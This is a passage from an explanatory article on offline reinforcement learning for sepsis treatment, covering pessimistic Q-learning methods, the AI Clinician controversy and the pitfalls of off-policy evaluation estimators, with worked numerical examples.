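We can apply this to the earlier example of vasopressin and lactate, with a reward of 1 for survival and γ = 1. Among patients with high lactate, 65% survived with later vasopressin and 55% without it. Among those with low lactate, 90% survived. The first round of regression gives these three rates as the values of the second decision. The first decision still has a value of zero, because no reward follows it directly.

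In the second round, the best available value is 0.65 for high lactate and 0.90 for low. Lactate turns high in 20% of patients who get early vasopressin and 40% of those who don't, so the values of the first decision are:

- early vasopressin: 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.85
- no early vasopressin: 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.80

These figures match the 15% and 20% mortality from the g-formula. Fitted Q-iteration does the same calculation backwards from the last decision, choosing the best treatment at each step. It therefore needs the same three causal assumptions, plus the Markov assumption. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network for the regression. Lu and colleagues tested a version of it on sepsis patients.

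### Why the highest estimate often belongs to a rare treatment

Suppose the records contain 1,003 patients in the same state. Of the 1,000 who received the usual dose, 900 survived. The other three received a rare dose, and all survived. The naive estimates of survival are 90% for the usual dose and 100% for the rare one, so a program that picks the dose with the highest estimate will recommend the rare dose.

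But three survivors are very weak evidence. If the rare dose saved only 37% of patients, three out of three would still survive about 5% of the time, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. The one-sided 95% lower limit on the survival rate is about 37% for the rare dose and about 88% for the usual dose. A doctor who wanted to avoid a serious mistake would give the usual dose.

Comparing many treatments makes the problem worse. Suppose ten rare doses each save only 70% of patients, and three patients received each dose. The chance that all three survived is 34% for any one dose, but the chance that this happened for at least one of the ten is 98.5%. Choosing the dose with the highest observed survival rate will therefore almost certainly mean choosing one that is worse than the usual dose and looked better by chance.

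The error also spreads to earlier decisions. In the lactate example, suppose three patients with high lactate received a very high dose of vasopressin and survived. The estimated value of high lactate rises from 0.65 to 1.00, which raises the value of giving early vasopressin to 0.92 and of withholding it to 0.94. The program now selects withholding, because more patients develop high lactate without early treatment, and the very high dose appears to guarantee that they survive.

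A neural network can make this mistake about a treatment that no patient received, because it extrapolates a value for every treatment. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this *extrapolation error*. A program that can experiment will try the overrated treatment and lower its estimate after a poor result, but a program limited to fixed records can't correct its estimate this way.

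Experiments with a simulated hopping robot showed this effect. One program controlled the robot and learned from the results, while a second ran the same algorithm on the same data without ever controlling it. The second did worse in every trial. Using data from a fully trained expert didn't solve the problem either, because the program trained on it soon picked actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged.

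### Batch-constrained, conservative and implicit Q-learning

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means giving a treatment a low value when the records contain little information about it. Ranking doses by their lower limits is a simple form of this. Three widely used algorithms achieve a similar effect in different ways.

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* rules out rare treatments before taking the maximum. In the version from Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, a cloned model estimates how often clinicians give each treatment in a state. A treatment is eligible only if its probability, divided by that of the most common treatment, exceeds a threshold τ. In the example this ratio is 3/1,000, so any threshold of 0.003 or more excludes the rare dose. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, while one near 1 makes the policy imitate the most common treatment. On recorded Atari games this algorithm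 beat the others they tested, but it often scored close to the policy that had produced the data, with that policy's random moves removed.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied a batch-constrained method to 6,660 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV. As expected of a method that stays close to the data, its recommendations differed only modestly from clinicians' practice. They were about the same for fluids, and in the first two hours after onset the method recommended vasopressors for 14.1% of patients, compared with the 10.7% who received them.

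*Conservative Q-learning* keeps every treatment available but lowers the values of those that clinicians seldom gave. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the regression in step 4. One version minimises

α × mean[log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ × mean[(y − Q(s, a))²],

where the means are over the recorded steps, y is the target from step 3 and the sum is over all treatments a′. The second term is the ordinary regression error. In the first term, the logarithm of the sum acts as a smooth maximum, so minimising it pushes down whichever treatments have high values. Subtracting Q(s, a) pushes the values of recorded treatments back up. Common treatments get this second push often, and rare ones hardly ever do.

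For the two doses in the example, a penalty weight of α = 0.001 lowers the value of the rare dose from 1.00 to 0.84 and leaves the usual dose at 0.90, so the usual dose now ranks higher. With α = 0.01, the value of the rare dose falls to 0.03. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value, and that the α needed shrinks as data accumulate. In practice the researcher has to choose α, and the swings in Zou and colleagues' vasopressin advice show that the choice matters.

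*Implicit Q-learning*, which Kostrikov and colleagues introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), estimates a value V(s) for each state using only the treatments in the records, so it avoids taking a maximum over treatments. It fits V by minimising the squared difference between Q and V, weighted by τ where Q is above V and by 1 − τ where Q is below V. This τ is unrelated to the batch-constrained threshold. At τ = 0.5, V is the average of the recorded treatments' values, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest of them. The target in step 3 becomes r + γV(s′).

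In the example, τ = 0.9 gives V = 0.903, so three lucky patients barely affect the value of the state. Weighted imitation then produces a policy. As *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes, it weights each recorded treatment in proportion to exp(β(Q − V)), where β controls how strongly the policy favours treatments with above-average values. With β = 10, the policy gives the rare dose to 0.8% of patients, compared with 0.3% in the records. With β = 0, the method is plain behaviour cloning.

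Pessimism can't make up for records that lack the relevant treatments. Steier (2025) surveys the theory in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* and describes coverage as the limiting factor. If the target policy leads to situations that the records don't cover, no method can reliably improve on current care without further assumptions. In such cases, Steier advises estimating a range for the policy's value and waiting for more data before using the policy.

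Pessimism also does not correct for confounding. In the first example of confounding, 67% of treated patients and 82% of untreated patients survived, although the treatment was beneficial. Suppose severity is missing from the chart and there are 100,000 patients in each group. The lower limits on survival are then 66.8% and 81.8%, so even a very cautious program will recommend against the treatment. Both options are common in the records, so none of the three algorithms will correct the error.

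### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues made the best-known attempt to learn a sepsis policy in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2018), before any of the three algorithms appeared. They developed their system on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a much larger Philips database covering many American hospitals.

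The data for each patient consisted of 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and past treatment, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis in four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 states. Each of the 25 actions combined one of five levels of total fluid with one of five levels of the highest vasopressor dose in the step. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with a discount factor of 0.99. Survival meant living to 90 days in MIMIC-III and to hospital discharge in the Philips data.

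Komorowski and colleagues used 80% of the MIMIC-III patients for training. They counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and turned the counts into probabilities. To guard against rare treatments, they dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then used *policy iteration*, which starts from a random policy, computes its value with the Bellman equation, switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. They did this for 500 different clusterings and kept the policy whose value had the highest lower confidence limit in the remaining 20% of patients.

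In the Philips data, the median value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the clinicians, estimated by reweighting patients whose care resembled the policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. On average, the AI Clinician's recommended doses were lower for fluid and higher for vasopressors than the doses patients received. Patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time if its recommendations had been followed.

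The estimate of 84.5 is implausibly high. In the Philips data, 16.4% of patients died, so the average reward before discounting was 83.6 − 16.4 = 67.2. Discounting over a full 72-hour trajectory lowers this to 56.6, close to the reported 56.9. By the same calculation, a policy that saved every patient would score 84.3. If the estimate were right, better doses of fluids and vasopressors would have prevented practically all deaths from sepsis, including deaths from causes that neither treatment addresses.

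### The critique and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published a detailed critique. The developers answered the same year, when Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, added new analyses. These are the main points:

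| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| The paper gave no evidence that the model of patients' transitions fits the data. | In simulations of the clinicians' policy, 22.47% of patients died and trajectories averaged 14.51 steps. The real figures were 22.5% and 14.42. |
| In most of the 500 models, giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' care. | That score reflects only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. The AI policy can't have the same bias, since it recommends more vasopressor. |
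| The method of evaluation gives little weight to patients whom the program would have treated differently, so it can avoid being judged on hard cases. | Where the two policies differ, the records allow little inference about either. There is no sign that this favours the AI policy. |
| The reward ignores blood pressure, so the program can't learn that low pressure needs treatment. | Survival is what matters to patients, and improving short-term measurements can make survival worse. |
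| Blood pressure can collapse and recover within a four-hour step. | Four hours is coarse, but was a compromise with the available data. |
| About two thirds of patients never received a vasopressor and had no need of the program, which might give the drug to patients with normal pressure. | This assumes the doctors were right. Deciding when to start a drug is one of the hardest decisions. The first model may have learned some wrong ones, so it needs prospective testing. |
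| Only about 2% of the Philips admissions remained in the analysis, and too little fluid seemed harmless there but harmful in MIMIC-III. | Many hospitals lacked reliable infusion records. The MIMIC-III test set was much smaller, so its results are noisier. |
| Ranking the measurements by importance doesn't explain individual recommendations. | True, but the aim was to compare the program with clinicians overall. |
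| The code was unavailable when the critics asked for it. | The code has been public since early 2019. |

Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version of the AI Clinician on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, it recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below target. Komorowski and colleagues reply that this was a different model, trained on different patients with hourly steps, and that one hand-picked case proves little. The case is indeed weak evidence about the AI Clinician itself. They also note that the patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests special circumstances.

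The reply about giving no drugs is less convincing. It explains why that policy's score is too high, but the explanation implies that the method can overrate a policy because of the kind of patients used to judge it. The AI policy was scored with the same method, so its score may also be too high. The AI policy recommends more vasopressor, which rules out one form of this bias but not others.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence on two other points. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code with 20,090 MIMIC-III admissions, then compared its simulated patients with the real ones and read the clinical notes for selected cases.

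The first finding is that far too many simulated stays ended early in the rebuilt model. The average length of a trajectory can match the real average even when the individual lengths don't match. The stays ended early because the code recorded patients who were still in intensive care at the time limit as moving straight to survival or death. The model doesn't track elapsed time, so it spread these artificial endings over the whole stay, and a critically ill patient could "recover" within four hours. Among simulated patients who left and survived, 52.8% were still on a vasopressor in their last step, compared with 4.9% of real ones.

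The second finding is that the rebuilt model can recommend doses that clinicians rarely gave. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues say that the AI Clinician does not suggest decisions that clinicians almost never made, and report that more than 5% of the recorded treatments matched its advice in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, 5% or less matched. In one state of the rebuilt model, the recommended treatment appeared in the records six times, and all six patients survived. The most common treatment had 148 survivors and 13 deaths. The lower limits on survival are about 61% for the recommended treatment and 87% for the most common one, so this is a real instance of the problem in the three-patient example, and a minimum count of five was too low to prevent it.

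One patient in that state was recovering well from heart surgery. Her doctors had already stopped or greatly reduced fluids and vasopressors, and were removing excess fluid. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min.

Ji and colleagues then examined the 100 states where clinicians had least often given the treatment the learned policy recommended. On average, each state had 6.4 examples of the recommended treatment and 154.5 of the most common one. The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, yet the policy recommended one in 87 of them, and a large dose in 49. These states account for 26.2% of the transitions in the training data. The policy's tendency to recommend vasopressors therefore probably comes at least partly from small samples, and its average recommendation is weak evidence that patients need more of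 the drug.

### Learned bias against aggressive treatment

Confounding biases the learned policy in the opposite direction. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) trained policies on 21,189 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III and found that the method tends to recommend too little treatment. The sickest patients get the most fluid and vasopressor, and they also die most often. If a state groups them with healthier patients, the patients in that state who received less treatment have better outcomes in the records, so the policy recommends less treatment for everyone in it.

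A clustering algorithm can easily create such mixtures because it groups patients by overall similarity across dozens of measurements. Two patients who agree on many unimportant measurements can be assigned the same state even if only one of them is in shock, and the state then omits a difference in severity that their charts record.

The proposed remedy is to give the important measurements more weight before clustering. Liu and colleagues used *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds weighted combinations of the measurements that correlate as strongly as possible with another set of variables. The other set contained the treatments given, whether the patient died, and whether the patient had sepsis or septic shock at the time. They clustered patients on the five strongest combinations, which gave 200 states.

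The new states separated patients in shock from the others more clearly. Where a state still contained both, the two groups received more similar vasopressor doses than before, which suggests that the new states include more of the information that guided doctors. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the new policy would save more lives. The bias may also persist, since the fluid and vasopressor doses the learned policy recommended were still closer to minimal treatment than to what doctors gave.

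Liu and colleagues also changed the form of the advice so that a doctor would see a range of acceptable doses, with a warning about any that never occurred in the data. They retrained the model on 100 resampled sets of patients and rejected only the treatments whose values were significantly below the best treatment's. They rejected 69.9% of the clinicians' actual treatments at a stated confidence of 99%. That confidence is overstated, because the test treats the 100 retrained models as independent evidence, and retraining the model enough times would make even a trivial difference significant.

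Adding a reward for short-term falls in the predicted risk of death lowered the share of rejected treatments to 64.0% and the average recommended fluid from 485 to 419 mL per four hours.

### Narrower questions

Some recent work has better defined the decisions that a policy guides. Zou and colleagues' 2025 designs separate vasopressin from norepinephrine. OVISS, also from 2025, covers only when to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine. Its rule, developed and checked on several sets of records, recommended vasopressin for more patients, and earlier, than usual care did.

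A single decision about starting a drug is easier to define, compare with practice and test in a trial than a choice among 25 combinations of doses. CHEST Physician reports that starting vasopressin earlier, when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine and had less organ failure, was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in the article, says the study shows that earlier vasopressin improves outcomes, but not that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. Her conclusion about earlier vasopressin depends on how well the researchers adjusted for severity of illness.

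## Estimating the value of a policy that nobody followed

A hospital considering a learned policy needs to know how its patients would fare under it, but the records only show how patients fared under the clinicians' own decisions. An analyst can try to estimate the policy's effect by reweighting the recorded patients, fitting a model of future rewards, simulating new patients, or combining these methods. Many studies also report a simpler comparison between patients whose care agreed with the policy and those whose care did not. All of these approaches depend on consistency, positivity and no unmeasured confounding, and each also has its own sources of error.

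### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to patients whose treatment was more likely under the target policy than under the clinicians' policy. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the target policy gives treatment a in state s, and b(a | s) the estimated probability that clinicians give it. A patient's weight w is the product of π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ) over every step of the stay. For n patients with total rewards G₁ to Gₙ, the estimated value is

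V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n.

In the first example of confounding, doctors left 20 of 100 severe patients and 80 of 100 mild patients untreated. To evaluate "treat no one", an analyst gives each untreated severe patient a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, since that patient represents five severe patients. Untreated mild patients get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and treated patients get zero. Ten of the untreated severe patients and eight of the untreated mild ones died, so the weighted number of deaths is 10 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 60. That is 30% of the 200 patients, the same as the standardisation estimate.

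Weights can become very large when there are many decisions. If a patient's treatment was twice as likely under the target policy as under the clinicians' policy at each of 15 steps, the patient's weight is 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Errors in the estimate of b multiply in the same way, so that estimate has to be well calibrated. Gottesman and colleagues tried unweighted estimators of this kind on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, and got estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range.

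*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

This is an average of observed outcomes, so it can't leave the range of outcomes that occurred. In return, the analyst accepts some bias in small samples. Here is an invented example with three patients and two decisions each:

| Patient | π/b at step 1 | π/b at step 2 | Weight | Survived |
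|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

With a reward of 1 for survival, ordinary importance sampling gives 4/3, or 133% survival, which is impossible. The weighted version gives 4/5.5, or 73%. This estimate depends almost entirely on patient A and would have been zero if A had died, even though 73% looks plausible for a sepsis policy.

Some versions weight each reward using only the treatments given up to that point, which makes the estimates less variable when rewards arrive throughout the stay. This makes no difference when the only reward is survival at the end.

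### Effective sample size

The usual measure of how much data supports a weighted estimate is the *effective sample size*:

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

If all three patients had the same weight, the effective sample size would be 3. With weights of 4, 1 and 0.5, it is 5.5²/17.25 = 1.75, so the 73% estimate has less support than a plain average of two patients would have.

The number of patients who still count falls fastest for a policy that always picks a single treatment in each state. Such a policy gives every other treatment a probability of zero, so a patient's weight drops to zero the first time the doctor chooses a different one. Suppose the policy and the clinicians agree 80% of the time at each of 15 steps, independently of earlier steps. The chance that they agree at every step is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, so about 136 of 3,855 patients would still count. At 70% agreement, about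 18 would.

These figures are close to those seen in practice. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, report an effective sample size of "only a few dozen" for a sepsis policy tested on 3,855 patients. Their earlier paper gives it as 25, counting every patient with a weight above zero. The formula would give 25 only if those patients' weights were equal, and less otherwise.

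If every stay had 15 steps, 25 full matches would imply between 71% and 72% agreement per step. The true agreement may have been much lower, because stays vary in length and short ones are far easier to match. At 50% agreement, one in 16 four-step stays matches in full, compared with one in about 33,000 fifteen-step stays. The 25 matching patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps, or 52 hours, for all patients. The estimate therefore mostly describes people who left the ICU or died within a day, and gives little information about the long, difficult stays for which a dosing policy would matter most.

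Even a policy close to current practice can match few patients' records. Gottesman and colleagues also tested a policy that always gives the clinicians' most common treatment in each state, and only 167 of the 3,855 patients' treatment matched it throughout. They recommend evaluating policies that allow more than one treatment per state. In Matsson and colleagues' study, allowing the three most common treatments instead of one increased the effective sample size almost tenfold.

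A confidence interval doesn't always show that a sample is too small. Many researchers compute one by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing patients at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the estimate. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used 10,000 such samples to compare an AI policy with clinicians' treatment of 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV. In the three-patient example, 30% of bootstrap samples would leave out patient A and give 0% survival, and 4% would contain only A and give 100%. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0% to 100%, which fairly reflects how little can be learned from three patients. But if all three had survived, every bootstrap sample would give 100% and the interval would have no width.

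### Why never treating anyone can score well

If the doctors in the 200-patient example had treated all 100 severe patients, the records would contain no untreated severe patients. The weighted estimate for "treat no one" would then come entirely from the 80 untreated mild patients, eight of whom died. The estimated mortality would be 10%, although the true figure is 30%.

When the records cover everything the target policy would do, the weights average about 1. Here the 80 mild patients have weights of 1.25 and the other 120 patients have weights of zero, so the average is 0.5, a warning that half the population is missing from the estimate. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, so its result looks normal unless the analyst also reports the average weight.

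Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in real data, where one weighted estimator made a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appear better than the learned policy, the clinicians' treatment and random treatment. Only patients who received neither treatment at any step had a weight above zero, and they were at lower risk to begin with. A program that searches for policies with high estimated values can also go wrong where data are scarce. In their experiments, learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, even though doctors almost always treated such patients.

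### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids long products of ratios. It follows the same steps as fitted Q-iteration, but where that method takes the highest value in the next state, this one takes the average value under the policy being evaluated:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)],

where the sum runs over all treatments a′. The value of the policy is then the average of Q over the patients' first states and the treatments the policy would give in them.

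In the earlier example of vasopressin and lactate, a policy might treat half of the patients with high lactate. The analyst averages their survival rates with and without the drug, 0.65 and 0.55, to get 0.60 for that state. Lactate became high in 40% of patients, and 90% of the others survived, so the policy's value is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.78. Every patient contributes to this calculation, including those whose care departed from the policy at some other step.

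Fitted Q-evaluation, like fitted Q-iteration, is unreliable for treatments that are rare in the records, and its output doesn't show whether a value is extrapolated or based on a thousand patients. It also can't correct for a poor choice of states or rewards. Rhee chose it as the least problematic method for the stroke registry because the effective sample size for importance sampling was only 0.21% of the data. Fitted Q-evaluation still produced an apparent gain that disappeared after adjustment for baseline severity.

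Some studies skip the separate evaluation and report the values that the learning algorithm assigned to its own policy. This is much worse, because the algorithm tends to choose treatments whose values it has overestimated by chance. In about 450 runs on the stroke data, Rhee found that these values were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation.

The estimate also depends on which Q the analyst averages. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, gives a formula for the "direct method" that averages Q over the target policy's treatments but estimates Q under the clinicians' policy. Applied literally at the start of a stay, this formula gives the value of following the target policy for one step and the clinicians' policy from then on. In the lactate example, it would return the clinicians'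 79% for any rule about treating high lactate, because that decision comes at the second step.

### Simulating patients

In *model-based evaluation*, the analyst estimates the probability of each next state after each treatment, simulates many patients under the target policy and averages their rewards. This gives the right answer if the model is right. In the lactate example, 78% of simulated patients would survive under the policy that treats half of those with high lactate.

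ICU models are seldom that good, and their errors tend to favour the learned policy. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, 21% of patients died, so the clinicians' policy had a discounted value of about 30. If every patient had survived, the value would have been about 51. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave the ICU after about seven steps instead of 13. Training a policy in a model favours whatever earns high rewards there, including actions that do so only because the model is wrong, and testing the policy in the same model repeats those errors.

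Using a separate simulator for the test reduces this problem, but the second simulator still needs to be realistic. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) trained policies on 5,000 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and scored them with 50 simulated runs from the first states of other patients. The random policy scored clearly worst, with an average reward of −8.27, so this evaluation can at least detect a very bad policy. More runs would reduce the effect of random variation between simulated patients but wouldn't make those patients more realistic. The paper also used a discount factor of only 0.7 to emphasise short-term effects. The training stays average 17 steps, and a reward 17 steps away counts for 0.2% of its size, so a high score may be only weak evidence about who eventually leaves the hospital alive.

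### Doubly robust estimators

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses weighted data to correct it. At each step of a patient's stay, working backwards from the last, it computes

V̂ₜ = V(sₜ) + ρₜ × [rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ, aₜ)].

V(sₜ) is the model's estimate of the state's value under the target policy, and ρₜ is the ratio π/b for that step. The term in brackets is the difference between what followed and what the model predicted.

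Suppose doctors treat 50 of 100 similar patients by coin toss, and 40 of those 50 survive. We want the survival rate if everyone received the treatment, which is 80%. The correct weight for a treated patient is 1/0.5 = 2. If a model predicts 70% survival with treatment, it expects 35 survivors among the 50, five too few. The corrected estimate is 70% + 2 × 5/100 = 80%. The table shows what happens when the analyst gets the model or the weight wrong:

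| Model's prediction | Weight | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (wrong) | 2 (right) | 80% |
| 80% (right) | 4 (wrong) | 80% |
| 70% (wrong) | 4 (wrong) | 90% |
| 50% (wrong) | 4 (wrong) | 110% |

The name refers to the first two rows, where only one of the two ingredients has to be correct. In ICU data, both are usually somewhat wrong. The last row shows that the estimate can then fall outside the range of possible values, which can't happen with a weighted average of outcomes.

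Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted doubly robust estimator to compare a learned policy with the clinicians' policy, random treatment and no treatment. The learned policy had the highest estimated value, although the estimates were noisy. Its advantage disappeared when they repeated the comparison with a weighted estimator that uses no model. They attribute at least part of the advantage to the model's overly optimistic predictions, which bias the doubly robust estimates.

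A recent study with a positive result used two of these methods together. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate clinicians' doses of fluid and vasopressor. A separate value model then chooses among several doses the language model proposes. Analysts can't compute weights for free-text advice because it has no explicit probability, so the researchers restricted the output to 25 combinations of doses and calculated the probability of each. On held-out MIMIC-III patients, the new policy's doubly robust value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q-evaluation also estimated a higher value for the new policy.

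Keeping the candidate policies close to clinicians' habits is a good design for evaluation, so Pei and colleagues had to cap fewer extreme ratios than for a policy that only maximised value. But they note that it doesn't guarantee enough data for every dose the policies select. The agreement between the two methods is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because a doubly robust estimate contains a model of future rewards much like the one in fitted Q-evaluation.

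### Comparing patients by agreement

The simplest evaluation, which needs none of these formulas, plots mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The graph is usually U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the difference is zero, which makes the policy appear to recommend the right doses. The AI Clinician paper reported this kind of pattern as part of its evidence.

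Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone. Both graphs were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors the graphs for all three policies were indistinguishable. For the policy of never treating, the distance from the recommendation is the dose itself, so mortality rises with distance because sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. The other two graphs look similar because of how researchers group the doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so when the groups are quartiles, the typical dose in every group but the highest is close to zero on the graph. Unless a policy recommends the highest group, its recommendation is therefore nearly the same as no treatment.

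VentPilot is a current example of a comparison by agreement. Lee and colleagues, at Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic and two New York universities, used offline reinforcement learning and intensivists' preferences to build a system that recommends ventilator settings. They published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), by Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, describes the results. After weighting, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days among 283 patients in Seoul, and 3.1 more among 1,011 at Mayo Clinic. (Ventilator-free days are usually the days in the first four weeks that a patient spends alive and off the ventilator.)

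A difference of this size can arise even if the recommended settings have no benefit. Imagine 100 patients whose lungs are easy to ventilate and who average 22 ventilator-free days, and 100 whose lungs are difficult to ventilate and who average 10. The choice of settings makes no difference to either group. The settings used match the recommendations for 80 of the easy patients and 40 of the difficult ones.

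| | Easy patients | Difficult patients | Average ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care agreed | 80 | 40 | 18 |
| Care did not agree | 20 | 60 | 13 |

Patients whose care agreed with the policy have five more ventilator-free days than the others. Weighting would remove this difference only to the extent that the chart recorded what made a patient difficult to treat. Bihorac points out that a clinician may have chosen a setting because of a change that was poorly recorded.

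Lee and colleagues also ran fitted Q-evaluation, which favoured VentPilot over the clinicians. That result is in units of the study's reward, so it can't confirm the figure of 5.0 days. Both results come from the same charts, so anything missing from the charts could bias both. The Mayo Clinic result does make it less likely that the association is a quirk of one hospital. Lee and colleagues call for further clinical evaluation, and the evidence so far supports that.

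Agreement with clinicians can be undesirable too. Doctors often stop vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care, and ICU databases don't label these decisions. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) cites studies in which the share of ICU deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%. A policy that learns to copy such withdrawals could stop vasopressors in a patient who still needs them. Measuring the average error of the policy's predictions did not detect this problem.

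### When estimators disagree

Researchers have used all these methods on sepsis, with different rewards and different groups of patients, so their results are hard to compare. Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on MIMIC-III sepsis patients to see how much these choices matter. The algorithms' apparent performance varied considerably with the estimator and the reward. In some combinations, policies that choose treatments at random scored higher than the reinforcement learning policies.

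Random dosing of vasopressors would be dangerous, so a high score for it more likely reflects a fault in the evaluation than good care. In Matsson and colleagues' study, for instance, the random policy's top score was due to one or two survivors. Luo and colleagues note that many studies have left random and imitation policies out of their comparisons. Including them takes almost no effort, and without them a reader can't tell whether a score above the clinicians' is unusual.

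Different estimators can also lead to different conclusions about the same two policies. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared two policies for sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, always giving intravenous fluid and never giving it. The outcome was based on SOFA scores, so lower values are better.

| Estimator | Always give fluid | Never give fluid |
|---|---|---|
| DRL | 66.29 (63.78 to 68.79) | 67.15 (62.42 to 71.88) |
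| LURE | 62.10 (60.16 to 64.04) | 68.63 (67.03 to 70.22) |

The DRL estimates don't distinguish between the policies, while those from LURE, the paper's new method, clearly favour giving fluid. LURE allows for treatments missing from the records. If that assumption fits the data well, its estimate is the better one. Its narrower intervals don't show which estimate is better, because they cover only the error from having a limited number of patients and are calculated as if the method's assumptions were true.

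*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* reports results from four estimators, namely simulation, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimator. This is good practice because a researcher who reports only one could pick the most flattering. However, the doubly robust estimate uses the values from fitted Q-evaluation, so the four results are not independent. Using several methods may also just show that the data are insufficient. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* applied weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation to three kinds of vasopressor policy and found wide variation, with overlapping confidence intervals.

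### Treatments that the records barely contain

ICU-Sepsis is a benchmark that turns MIMIC-III records into a fixed simulator with 713 states and 25 treatments, so that researchers can compare policies exactly. The records contain enough data, defined as more than 20 occurrences, for only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment. For the rest, the benchmark's developers had to assume what happens next. By default, a rare treatment has the average effect of the common treatments in that state. Users can instead choose a rule under which any rare treatment leads to death.

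*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) calculates how much this choice matters. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0, so the values are survival rates. The last column of the table adds the most favourable case, in which everyone who receives a rare treatment survives.

| Policy | Patients given a rare treatment at least once | Survival if rare treatments kill | Survival if they act like the average common one | Survival if they always save |
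|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy limited to common treatments | 0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, rare treatments allowed | 13.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 98.9% | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

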